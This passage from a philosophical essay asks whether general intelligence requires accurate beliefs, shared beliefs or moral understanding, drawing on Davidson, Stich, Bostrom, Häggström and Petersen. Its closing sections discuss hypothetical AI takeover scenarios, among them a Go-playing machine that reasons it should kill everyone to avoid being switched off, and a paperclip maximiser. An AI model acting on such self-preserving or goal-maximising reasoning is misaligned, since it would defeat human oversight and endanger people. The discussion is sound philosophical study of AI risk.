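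This is a good description of how careful people think, but it is less clear that machines can't do it. An AI system that writes software will often look for the cause when a test fails unexpectedly, and it sometimes finds that the test was wrong rather than the program. Haugeland could answer that the system does this because engineers trained it to, and that it has nothing at stake. But if it checks its work as reliably as someone who cares, its beliefs will be about as accurate. Haugeland and Smith would then need a separate argument that general intelligence requires caring as well as checking.

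Smith's standard is also very high. He wanted judgment to include wisdom and "even virtue", which many people lack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), an essay in *Ethics and International Affairs*, calls his conception highly idealized but allows that it may be the right standard for intelligence. The abstract of his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment* introduces reckoning and judgment as two kinds of intelligence. A system that could only reckon would lack the kind he considered more important.

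### Musk on truth-seeking

The best-known current version of the argument comes from Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the chatbot Grok. In an interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath on 30 November 2025, he said that "you can make an AI go insane" by forcing it to believe falsehoods, because they lead to bad conclusions. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he added that a model that learns from the internet will absorb a lot of propaganda and then have trouble reasoning, because the lies are incompatible with reality. His warning applies Quine's idea of a web of belief to AI. Musk was talking about safety rather than the definition of AGI, but if he is right, a system with enough false beliefs would also be bad at reasoning in general.

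Musk gave a different account on 5 February 2026. In an interview published as *Elon Musk*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI could go insane if its makers programmed it to lie or gave it incompatible axioms. Believing a falsehood, believing a contradiction and telling a lie are different things, so Musk needs a separate argument for each.

A system that accepts a contradiction must be wrong about something, but the contradiction doesn't have to ruin the rest of its reasoning. Classical logic does allow a system to prove anything from a contradiction. Suppose a system accepts both that a drug is safe and that it isn't. Since the drug is safe, either the drug is safe or the Moon is made of cheese. But the drug isn't safe, so the Moon is made of cheese. People, however, hold contradictory beliefs for years without drawing such conclusions, and logicians have devised systems of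 rules that block the proof.

To support his claim that lying can drive an AI mad, Musk cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. But HAL had conflicting orders rather than false beliefs, and a film is not evidence about real systems. Musk's answer to an objection also counts against his claim. When Patel pointed out that Nazi and Soviet physicists had discovered new science, Musk replied that being stuck in a system "doesn't mean you believe in that system". That was surely true of some of them, which means people can repeat an official falsehood for years and still reason well about rockets. It is therefore hard to see why lying should drive a machine mad.

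Some of the scientists did believe in Nazi ideology. Philipp Lenard, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905, became a committed Nazi and dismissed Einstein's relativity as Jewish physics. His case partly supports Musk's view, since a political belief kept him from accepting some of the best physics of his time. But that belief did not make him insane or take away his general intelligence.

Even Musk's critics accept part of his argument. In *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Lee (2025) argued that keeping Grok "non-woke" would mean restricting the knowledge it draws on, and that "deliberate delusions" would make it less useful. He noted that in May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its standing instructions. Critics on the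 right had made a similar complaint about Google in February 2024, when its Gemini system drew female popes and Black Nazis after the company had adjusted it to show a wider range of people. Google apologized. Lee thought Google's error was easier to fix because better data would correct it. Both episodes resulted from changes to what the systems produced, and the systems may still have had accurate beliefs, so neither episode shows what happens to a system that has a false belief.

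### What a false belief costs

Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up an agent's rewards across environments and gives simpler environments more weight, makes it possible to put a number on the damage. Imagine only three environments. In one the agent plays a simple game, in another it sorts parcels, and in the last it prescribes drugs. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with accurate beliefs earns 0.9 in each, so its score is

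0.9 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.7875.

Another agent is identical except that it believes the dangerous drug is harmless. This makes no difference to games or parcels, but it cuts the agent's reward for prescribing to 0.1. Its score is

0.9 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.6875.

The false belief lowers the agent's score by 0.1, or about an eighth. The agent still outscores one that has no false beliefs but is a little slower at everything, which earns 0.75 in each environment and scores about 0.656 overall. If accuracy were a condition of intelligence, this ranking would make no sense, because only the slower agent would be intelligent.

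The result changes if the false belief affects the agent's other tasks. If protecting the belief also ruined its parcel-sorting, so that it earned 0.1 there too, its score would fall to 0.4875. If it ruined the agent's performance on every task, the score would be 0.0875, and nobody would call the agent generally intelligent. So the measure supports the accuracy view for a mind with errors nearly everywhere, but not for one with a few errors that don't affect its other tasks.

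Smith would object that a measure of reward can't distinguish reckoning from judgment. That objection is fair, but it means he can't appeal to the practical harm of false beliefs, because a measure of reward already includes that harm.

### Useful falsehoods and Galileo's tides

False beliefs sometimes help. Many Victorian reformers believed that foul smells caused cholera. In the summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament paid for a huge new system of sewers, which carried the waste away from the water that Londoners drank. The sewers did a great deal to rid the city of cholera, although the disease spreads through water and not through smells. (An engineer who uses Newton's laws is a different case. She knows that they are only approximately true, so she has no false belief.)

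A defender of accuracy can fairly reply that, about ten years earlier, the same theory had led the authorities to flush London's cesspools into the Thames to get rid of the smell, which contaminated the drinking water. A true theory would have led them to the right decision both times. A false belief may be useful in one situation, but a general intelligence has to cope with many, and across them true beliefs are usually more useful. A system that does well across many fields is therefore very likely to have largely accurate beliefs about them. But this doesn't make accuracy a separate requirement, since anyone who thinks capability is enough can accept the whole argument.

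Plenty of able people hold false beliefs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks that Musk sincerely holds a number of very wrong beliefs and that some of them are useful for his purposes. Mowshowitz still credits him with building great companies.

The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* reports that Musk wants AI systems to pass a "Galileo test" by telling the truth however unpopular it is. Galileo was right that the Earth moves, but his favourite proof was wrong. He argued that the Earth's motion causes the tides by making the seas slosh about, and he ridiculed Kepler for thinking, correctly, that the Moon had anything to do with them. If intelligence required accurate beliefs about the tides, Galileo would not count as intelligent.

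### Questions with no agreed standard

The demand for accuracy is hardest to apply to contested social beliefs. Musk told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and that "reality is the best verifier", since a rocket with a design error blows up. But no such experiment shows whether a murderer deserves to die. When Kamath asked him whether truth was binary, Musk said that one could give each basic claim a probability, giving the example that the sun will rise tomorrow. Nobody would know how to settle a bet about what murderers deserve, whereas everyone could see who won a bet on the sunrise.

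Lee faces the same difficulty. He lists conclusions he expects a well-read model to reach, including that vaccines are effective, that diversity programmes bring measurable benefits, and that the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was a violent insurrection. Experts agree that vaccines are effective, but they disagree about how much diversity programmes achieve, and whether the attack was an "insurrection" depends partly on how one defines the word. Marking a system on the whole list would therefore test its accuracy on some items and its agreement with Lee on others.

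Even plain description can leave room for choice. Smith pointed out that the number of islands in a group depends on how big an outcrop must be to count as an island, so two surveyors could map the same coast perfectly and report different totals.

### Holding a belief and being able to revise it

A demand for accurate beliefs can mean that a system must hold a particular belief (a demand on content) or that it must be able to revise its current beliefs, whatever they are, in response to evidence (a demand on process).

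Two systems can hold nearly the same beliefs but respond very differently to evidence. Suppose two systems both rate a drug as safe, but the first assigns a probability of 0 to the claim that it harms the liver, and the second assigns 0.001. A test of their beliefs at this point would find no real difference between them. Then five independent studies appear, each with a result that is ten times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is safe. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, each study multiplies the odds of harm by ten. The second system's odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 100 to 1, a probability of 99%. The first system's odds stay at 0, because 0 multiplied by ten is still 0.

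In the three environments, too, the agent with the false belief would score almost as high as if it had been right from the start, provided it corrected its mistake early. If it discovered the mistake after a tenth of its time as a prescriber and then did as well as the accurate agent, it would earn 0.82 for prescribing instead of 0.1, and its total score would be 0.7775.

Most of the arguments for accuracy support only the demand on process. In the example of the drug company, the damage came from the system's inability to give the belief up. If it had been able to, the hospital reports would have corrected the belief at the first step. Deferring to the world, as Smith describes it, is also something a mind does with its beliefs, and an ancient astronomer could do it while believing that the sun went round the Earth. Haugeland's chess player has to take the impossible move seriously, but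 she doesn't have to be right about what happened. Salvaggio describes intelligence as, among other things, an impulse to produce and resolve doubt, which can also lead to a wrong answer.

The argument from failed plans supports only a loose requirement on what a system believes. To succeed in many fields, a system needs a great many true beliefs, but it doesn't need to hold any particular belief about a contested question.

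In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) argues that a system can plan brilliantly within a false model of reality, and that definitions of AGI based on breadth of ability miss this. He would also require two kinds of self-correction. Epistemic generality is the ability to discover that basic assumptions in one's own world model are false, incomplete or contradictory, and to rebuild the model. Normative generality is the ability to re-examine one's goals and recognize that one of them is incoherent, destructive, based on a false premise or not worth pursuing. Geudens opposes government and corporate control over AI, and he self-published the essay in his newsletter, Popular AI, so it has not been peer reviewed.

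It is reasonable to want epistemic generality, which doesn't require a system to share anyone's opinions. But Geudens goes too far when he denies that a system is generally intelligent if it can never revise its most important premises. Many able people have a religious or political conviction that no evidence would change. If that doesn't disqualify them, a few fixed beliefs should not disqualify a machine. Requiring only that a system can revise most of its beliefs when the evidence calls for it would still exclude one that could never learn it was wrong.

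Even the modest version depends on what counts as revising a belief. A language model can revise a belief during a conversation, but its weights usually stay the same, so it may express the old belief to the next user. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, was in a somewhat similar position. He could follow an argument but would soon forget it, and he still scored above average on intelligence tests. It would also be a mistake to reward a system for responding to pressure rather than evidence, as when it drops a true belief because a user sounds annoyed.

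Normative generality also has a problem. Suppose a system that wants only to make paperclips examines this goal carefully, finds no contradiction or false premise in it, and keeps it. If Geudens requires only the ability to examine goals, the system has normative generality and may still turn everything into paperclips. If he requires it to see that paperclips are not worth it, he is again making a demand on content, and he has to say which goals are worth pursuing. He admits that humans have not settled that question.

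If the requirement were about how a system forms its beliefs, the judges would have a better test than asking for its verdict on capital punishment. They could show it a strong new study on whether executions deter murder, then a badly flawed one, and see whether its confidence changed by a sensible amount each time. They could then repeat the test with studies that pointed the other way. A system that passed might still oppose the death penalty, since someone can believe that executions deter murder and still think executions are wrong.

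## The view that having beliefs requires broad agreement with people

Before judges can test how a system revises its beliefs, they have to know what it believes. If they show it a study on deterrence and read its reply, they assume that it uses "executions" to mean executions. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can work out what a speaker means without assuming that she is right about most things. He concluded that we would have no reason to think a creature had beliefs if it seemed wrong about nearly everything. If he was correct, any thinker we can recognise must, in a sense, share our beliefs.

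### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked how one could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of her thoughts. Suppose a linguist is staying in a village whose language no outsider knows. A woman looks out of her window and says "Sela ruko." The linguist looks out too and sees a goat in the vegetable garden. He might proceed as follows:

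1. He can tell from her manner that she accepts the sentence as true. He doesn't yet know what it means or what she believes.
2. He can't find out either one separately. If the sentence means that a goat is in the garden, she believes that a goat is there. If it means that a wolf is in the garden, she believes that a wolf is there, and she is mistaken. He is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to find both.
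3. To make a start, he assumes that she is right about what is in plain view. Over several weeks she accepts the sentence when there is a goat in the garden and rejects it when there are only hens. He guesses that "Sela ruko" is true, whenever someone says it, if and only if a goat is in the garden at the time.
4. He checks the guess against her other sentences. "Sela" should turn up when she talks about a goat on the roof, and "ruko" when she talks about the beans in the garden.
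5. One foggy evening she says "Sela ruko" when the animal is a large dog. By now he has good evidence of what the words mean, and the fog explains the slip, so he can say that she has made a mistake.

Step 4 matters because a language has a limited number of words but can form endlessly many sentences from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson*, Davidson thought that a modified version of the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth could explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their words.

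Suppose the linguist drops the assumption in step 3 and decides that "sela" means "wolf". He then has to say that the woman thinks she sees wolves every day where there are only goats, that she thinks wolves eat grass and give milk, and that she happily sends her children out to bring the wolves home. With each mistake, it becomes harder to see what makes these beliefs about wolves. The sensible conclusion is that she was talking about goats.

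People reason like this in their own language too. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines a friend who points at a passing ketch and calls it a handsome yawl. Both are sailing boats with two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and has not misjudged where the mast stands.

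The linguist and the friend's companion are both following the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreters had to follow it, although the name suggests a kindness. He wrote, "If we want to understand others, we must count them right in most matters."

A critic could accept all this as advice to linguists and still deny the conclusion about minds. A detective has to assume that the burglar left some trace, but the burglar may have left none. Likewise, a creature could perhaps have thousands of false beliefs that no interpreter would ever discover. Davidson rejected the comparison because he thought that meaning is public. Children learn a language from what other people say and do, so an interpreter with enough evidence could find out everything a speaker means. In "Radical Interpretation" he wrote that if we can't interpret a creature as having beliefs "largely consistent and true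 by our own standards", we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. Philosophers who think that beliefs could be hidden from every interpreter will reject this step, and without it the argument is only about how to learn a language.

### From agreement to truth

The linguist and the woman could agree and both be wrong. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson tried to show that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. He imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would lead the woman to accept any sentence. Using the linguist's method, this interpreter would find her mostly right by its own standards. Since those standards are correct, most of her beliefs must be true.

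Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985) that Davidson's argument works only if an omniscient interpreter exists. If there were one, people in that situation would be mostly right, but it doesn't follow that we are mostly right as things stand. Anthony Brueckner replied that the interpreter needn't exist in our world, since one in some merely possible world could know all about ours. Davidson came to think he could make his case better without the omniscient interpreter.

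The same essay contains a more useful argument. Davidson held that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever usually causes it. If goats usually cause the woman to say "Sela ruko", then the sentence is about goats, and she is usually right when she says it. (Despite the essay's title, Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, reads the essay as a theory of justification rather than of truth.) This argument doesn't need the omniscient interpreter, but it makes belief depend on contact with the world, which matters a good deal in the case of a computer.

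### Certainties and Mrs T

Ludwig Wittgenstein had already written in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people who communicate in a language must agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. He compared this to measuring. If two carpenters defined a metre in the same way but got wildly different lengths every time they measured a table, nobody would call what they were doing measuring.

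In *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last eighteen months of his life, Wittgenstein wrote that inquiry has to take some things for granted, as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. A historian who wonders whether an assassin acted alone takes for granted that the Earth existed at the time. Wittgenstein also thought that if someone makes certain false statements, it becomes unclear whether he understands them.

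It would be risky to make sharing these certainties a requirement for having a mind. One of Wittgenstein's examples was our shared belief that it is impossible to get to the Moon. His notes were published in 1969, the year Neil Armstrong walked on it. Wittgenstein did allow that such certainties can shift over time, so his view requires a thinker to have some firm background but lets parts of that background change.

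Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes someone who lost that background. Mrs T worked for his family when he was a child. She had been deeply shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901, and in her sixties she often talked about it. In her seventies she gradually lost her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. In Stich's slightly idealised account, when asked a few weeks before her death what had happened to McKinley, she could still say "McKinley was assassinated." But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she had died herself. Almost everyone Stich asked about the case said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

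Mrs T had lost beliefs rather than acquired false ones. Her case supports the claim that nobody can hold a belief in isolation, but it doesn't show that the surrounding beliefs must be true, or that everyone must have the same ones. A Christian who expects McKinley to rise at the Last Judgement and an atheist who doesn't can both believe that someone assassinated him. Both know that he stopped breathing and that Theodore Roosevelt succeeded him as president. Current chatbots can answer all the questions that Mrs T couldn't, so if they don't believe that McKinley was assassinated, it must be for some other reason.

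### How much agreement the argument secures

Davidson's phrase "most matters" is hard to make precise because, as he admitted in the 1983 essay, there is probably no useful way to count beliefs. Anyone who believes that 3 is less than 4 presumably also believes that it is less than 5, 6 and every larger number. A person could therefore have any number of true beliefs and still be wrong about everything we care about.

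An interpreter relies on some kinds of agreement before others. In Davidson's "Radical Interpretation", the interpreter first looks for simple logic in the speaker's language, such as a word that works like "not". Next come sentences that people accept or reject as their surroundings change, such as a sentence about a nearby goat. The interpreter leaves until last the sentences on which speakers disagree, or which they accept regardless of their surroundings.

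Contested social beliefs fall into that last group. Suppose the villagers are split over whether to hang murderers. The linguist has to learn their words from sentences other than "Hanging is just", because nothing he can observe leads all of them to accept it. He can then report that half the village is for hanging and half against it, and charity gives him no reason to side with either half. As Davidson put it, the purpose of the method is "to make meaningful disagreement possible".

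Kant and Beccaria disagreed about capital punishment, but they agreed that hanging kills people, that murderers have killed someone and that courts pass sentences. They also agreed on some points about justice, such as that a state should not knowingly punish an innocent person. If someone called a punishment "just" whenever the judge wore a green hat, and saw no difference between hanging a murderer and hanging a baby, we would probably decide that she wasn't talking about justice. So the argument does require anyone with opinions about justice to share some beliefs about it, but only of the kind that Kant and Beccaria shared. The judges who object to an AI system's view of capital punishment must understand that view to reject it. If Davidson is right, they are already crediting the system with enough shared beliefs to have a view.

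A mind can also hold a startling theory and still get ordinary facts right. Bishop Berkeley believed that tables and chairs consist of ideas, but he agreed with everyone else about where the chairs were. *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of Stich's book, notes that many first-year students conclude that Berkeley must have been mad, and that most of them change their minds once they learn his arguments.

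It isn't always clear whether two people have different beliefs or are using different concepts. Davidson thought that no evidence could force us to attribute a disagreement to one rather than the other. Even the dispute over whether a bank's lending rule is "racist" might be a difference of opinion about racism rather than a difference in concepts. In psychology, researchers at Princeton, including Griffiths, have begun to study a similar distinction between disagreements in which people evaluate the same thing differently and those in which they represent it differently. They argue that attempts to settle a conflict can backfire if people overlook the second possibility.

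### Reasonable mistakes

Taken literally, the principle of charity would require interpreters to credit people with truths they had no way of knowing. Richard Grandy made this objection in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) with the example of Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden. Paul's remark would be true if it were about the man in the garden, but Paul is obviously talking about the man in front of him, so he is wrong.

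Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, which tells an interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the way ours are. In Daniel Dennett's version, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, we should ascribe to people the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Under this principle, people's beliefs have to be intelligible but needn't be true. For example, an ancient astronomer who thought the Sun went round the Earth believed what most of us would have believed in his place.

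Davidson could accept much of this, since he had always allowed for errors that an interpreter can explain. In his later work he also divided charity into two principles, according to a summary from Lander University. The principle of coherence has the interpreter look for logical consistency in the speaker's thought. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances. This is close to Grandy's idea, although Davidson still thought that most of the resulting beliefs had to be true.

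Grandy's principle of humanity makes sense of some mistakes by language models. If a model's training text ends in the spring and a government falls in the summer, the model may go on naming the old prime minister, as would a person who had read nothing since the spring. But the principle also adds a requirement that the model think like a human, and it is hard to say what we would believe if we had read a large part of the internet but had never seen a goat. A strange intelligence of the kind Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe might reach true beliefs about goats in a way that no person would. Davidson's rule suits such a mind better because it counts the mind as right without requiring it to think as we do.

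### Minds that nobody could interpret

A more radical objection is that we should not judge whether a creature has beliefs by whether we can understand it. Stich reports an argument for this from other philosophers. In it, we stand at one end of a long line of people. Each person has nearly the same beliefs as the next, but the differences add up, and the person at the far end is completely unintelligible to us. That person may still perceive, plan and act successfully, perhaps more successfully than we do. Our own descendants could become just as unintelligible to us if science keeps changing. On this argument, it would be "perverse parochialism" to deny that they had beliefs.

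Davidson had considered a similar case about languages. Someone might claim that Plutonian can't be translated into English but can be translated into Saturnian, which we understand. Davidson replied that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if we doubted that, we should wonder whether we had understood Saturnian. This is a good reply to the Saturnian example, but it is less convincing about the line of people, because we can suppose that the person at the far end has a brain like ours that does the same kind of work with different beliefs.

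Stich's own view is more qualified than the critics'. He thinks that when we say what someone believes, we are comparing their state of mind with one we could be in. Similarity comes in degrees and depends on the purpose of the comparison. The producers of a quiz show might say that a little girl knows that E = mc², while a physics teacher would say that she doesn't. Whether we would say that Mrs T believes McKinley was assassinated also depends on the setting. Stich imagines telling her that her husband is receiving painful electric shocks, and that she can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated or a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button, and it is hard not to say that she believes he was assassinated.

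On this account, our ordinary notion of belief developed for dealing with people similar to us, and applying it to very different minds leads to unclear or contradictory results. An anthropologist can still describe an unfamiliar way of thinking at length, by explaining how its parts fit together and how people use them, even if no short English sentence states any of those people's beliefs. Stich once concluded that the content we ascribe to beliefs was too vague and too dependent on the observer for a scientific psychology to use, but he was less sure thirteen years later.

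If Stich is right, failing Davidson's test doesn't show that a creature is unintelligent. The person at the far end of the line could solve any problem we can, and we still couldn't say what he believed. To conclude that a creature we can't interpret isn't generally intelligent, a defender of the test must also argue that intelligence requires beliefs we could recognise.

### Language models as believers

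Language models are much easier to interpret than a person who disagrees with us about almost everything. They mostly use words as we do, and they rarely make absurd claims, such as that dead people go to work. If agreement in what they say were enough for having beliefs, language models would easily qualify.

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson argued that passing the test isn't enough to show that a computer has beliefs. He accepted that we have to judge a mind by what we can observe from outside, but thought that a typed conversation leaves out too much, because the interpreter sees the words but not what in the world causes them. A linguist who had only a villager's letters in an unfamiliar language, with no pictures and no visits, might work out that "sela" often occurs near "ruko" without ever learning that "sela" means "goat". On Davidson's view, a speaker's words have meaning because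 of a history of dealings with things and with other speakers. A program could therefore produce all the right sentences about goats without believing any of them.

This challenge is serious for a model that has learned only from text, and less serious for one that also processes photographs or controls a robot. Even a text-only model may be indirectly connected to goats through the people who wrote its training text, who had seen plenty of them. Similarly, nobody alive today ever met McKinley, but we can think about him because other people passed on his name. Davidson could reply that a historian who never met McKinley has at least met other people, and so knows what kind of thing McKinley was.

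Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever develop the idea of indirect connection in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They imagine a program that assesses loan applications and labels an applicant called Lucie "high risk". To explain how the label could mean anything, they turn to externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as a word's history. Philosophers built externalist theories around human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever propose to remove the parts that apply only to humans and keep the general principles. On an approach like this, a program's output could be about credit risk even if the program shared very few of a banker's beliefs.

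*Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues that systems like ChatGPT fully understand language and have beliefs, desires and intentions. It starts from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question generally takes knowledge, and knowing something involves believing it. Like Chen and colleagues, the paper doesn't treat errors as disqualifying the models. Critics will object to the starting point, because part of the dispute is whether a model "answers" questions in the sense that implies knowledge.

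Cappelen and Dever end by speculating that language models might have thoughts that don't fit into human concepts. Davidson held that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. Their evidence doesn't easily answer him, because it consists of replies that we understand. The best evidence for an alien thought would probably be a model's success at a task, if no belief we could state would explain that success.

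Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious in "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024). They look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence for representations is good. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

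Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence about action inconclusive. According to interpretationism, the family of theories that includes Davidson's, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they make sense of. An interpreter can't ascribe a single set of beliefs and desires to a chatbot that will play a saint or a villain on request. A long project provides better evidence. During the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's steps had to fit together and serve one end, and an interpreter could explain many of them by supposing that Claude had certain beliefs about prime numbers. But a line in a customer's instructions can reverse what the same system says about capital punishment, so the interpreter has much weaker grounds for ascribing to it any belief on that subject.

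## The view that moral understanding is required

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a system's moral beliefs, such as what it believes about capital punishment, could bear on its intelligence. They think a system with appalling values, or with no grasp of values at all, would lack something a general intelligence has. They disagree about why. Some expect a good enough reasoner to discover the moral truth, while others think a general intelligence must be able to question its own goals. Still others argue that thinking cannot work without values, or that being intelligent partly means being good.

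### Finding the moral truth

If there are moral facts, as realists believe, a system that reasons much better than we do might discover more of them, just as it might discover more about the stars. Even Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, accepts part of this. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", but that its motives would be up to its designers.

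Better moral thinking does not guarantee better behaviour. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims that would all have to be true before we could count on a superintelligent system to behave morally:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is. (Philosophers more often use this term for the view that moral claims express beliefs.)
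- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act on it.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute every part of it.

Anti-realists reject the first claim. If calling an execution unjust only expresses an attitude, there is no fact about its justice for a reasoner to find. People with similar feelings may still come to agree after a long discussion, but a machine without those feelings would have no reason to agree with them. Moral argument can still have a point on this view. Häggström, who is very sceptical of moral realism, says he argues about ethics almost every day.

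The usual objection to internalism is that we can imagine an amoralist, a person who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care. Häggström describes an AI version, a system that wants only to win at Go. It works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and responds, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games". Internalists reply that an amoralist doesn't really believe that killing is wrong, and only knows that other people call it wrong, as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

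Psychopaths may be real amoralists. In "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" (2010), Maaike Cima and colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy volunteers judged moral dilemmas in much the same way. Other researchers have found differences in how psychopaths judge such dilemmas, so the experiments don't settle the matter. They also don't show whether the offenders really believed what they said about right and wrong. But even if the internalists are correct, an amoralist could still state every moral argument, and predict what would outrage people, as well as anyone, so a test of moral understanding would reveal no deficit.

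Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, hopes that superintelligent systems will become kind. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that they might very probably converge on compassionate values even if they started out "kind of nasty". He has tried to convince himself of this but hasn't "quite managed to yet". He still called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". But the thesis is compatible with his hope, since it is not a prediction about which minds we will get.

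Even if Goertzel is right, compassion would be an effect of great intelligence rather than part of it. He is also talking about minds far more intelligent than ours, so a system could reach the human level, and count as generally intelligent, long before it became compassionate.

### From paperclips to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more detailed argument that doesn't begin with moral facts. It begins with Bostrom's system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible:

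1. The system's makers cannot fully specify this goal in advance. They would have to say whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long does. They would also have to say whether a clip still counts if the factory has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it.
2. The system therefore has to learn what its final goal is. This seems impossible, because it would need a standard for preferring one version of the goal to another, and meeting that standard would then be its real goal.
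3. Yet people seem to do it. Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he has learned something. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence, which is too formal to be a goal itself. The system looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and with the rest of what it wants.
4. A coherent plan has to hold together over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag herself to the hospital. A coherent planner can't be at war with her future self in this way.
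5. A computer program can copy itself, split or merge with another program, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a successor. It should therefore treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own.
6. The same is true of the past. The system's designers are its predecessors, and what they wanted paperclips for helps to determine what its goal is. Their goals are in turn bound up with other people's. A system that tries to make all these goals cohere is, Petersen thinks, reasoning ethically.

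If this is right, the system will want to make useful paperclips, and it will leave some people alive to use them.

The argument is ingenious, but its last step is doubtful. A woman may discover that her parents raised her to take over the family butcher's shop. This explains a lot about her ambitions, but she can still become a vegetarian without being incoherent. Coherence also seems to permit terrible goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about copies and successors would rule out such a character, but Caligula could know that nothing deep separates him from his victims and still enjoy their pain.

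Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to program in full, such as making clips of one exact alloy and shape. He also points out that a chain of plausible claims is less plausible than any one of them. If each of his six steps had an 82% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were right would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%. Petersen gives the same estimate for the chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical. That chance is high enough to matter to anyone worried about AI, but a condition of intelligence would have to hold for every intelligent system.

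### Being able to question a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the ability to reflect on one's goals is part of general intelligence. They reached this view by examining a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the argument's two premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

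Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A superintelligence is supposed to exceed us in virtually every kind of thinking, so its intelligence is general. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who looks for good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army commander who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the adult understands that the point is for both to enjoy the game.

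Müller and Cannon's best argument uses a story told by people who fear AI, in which a machine whose only goal is to win at Go realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that its chances would improve if it killed everybody. To work this out, the machine has to think about much more than the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They say the line between the thoughts it can and cannot have "seems to be arbitrary".

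Häggström replies that the machine could certainly consider that thought, but might not accept it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for the Go machine, since to such a machine "utility" just means winning games. This argument is less convincing, because when Müller and Cannon write that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, they don't mean better for winning at Go. A machine that took them to mean that would have misunderstood a simple English sentence. Häggström doesn't need this argument, though, because his machine can also understand the sentence as we do and answer "so what".

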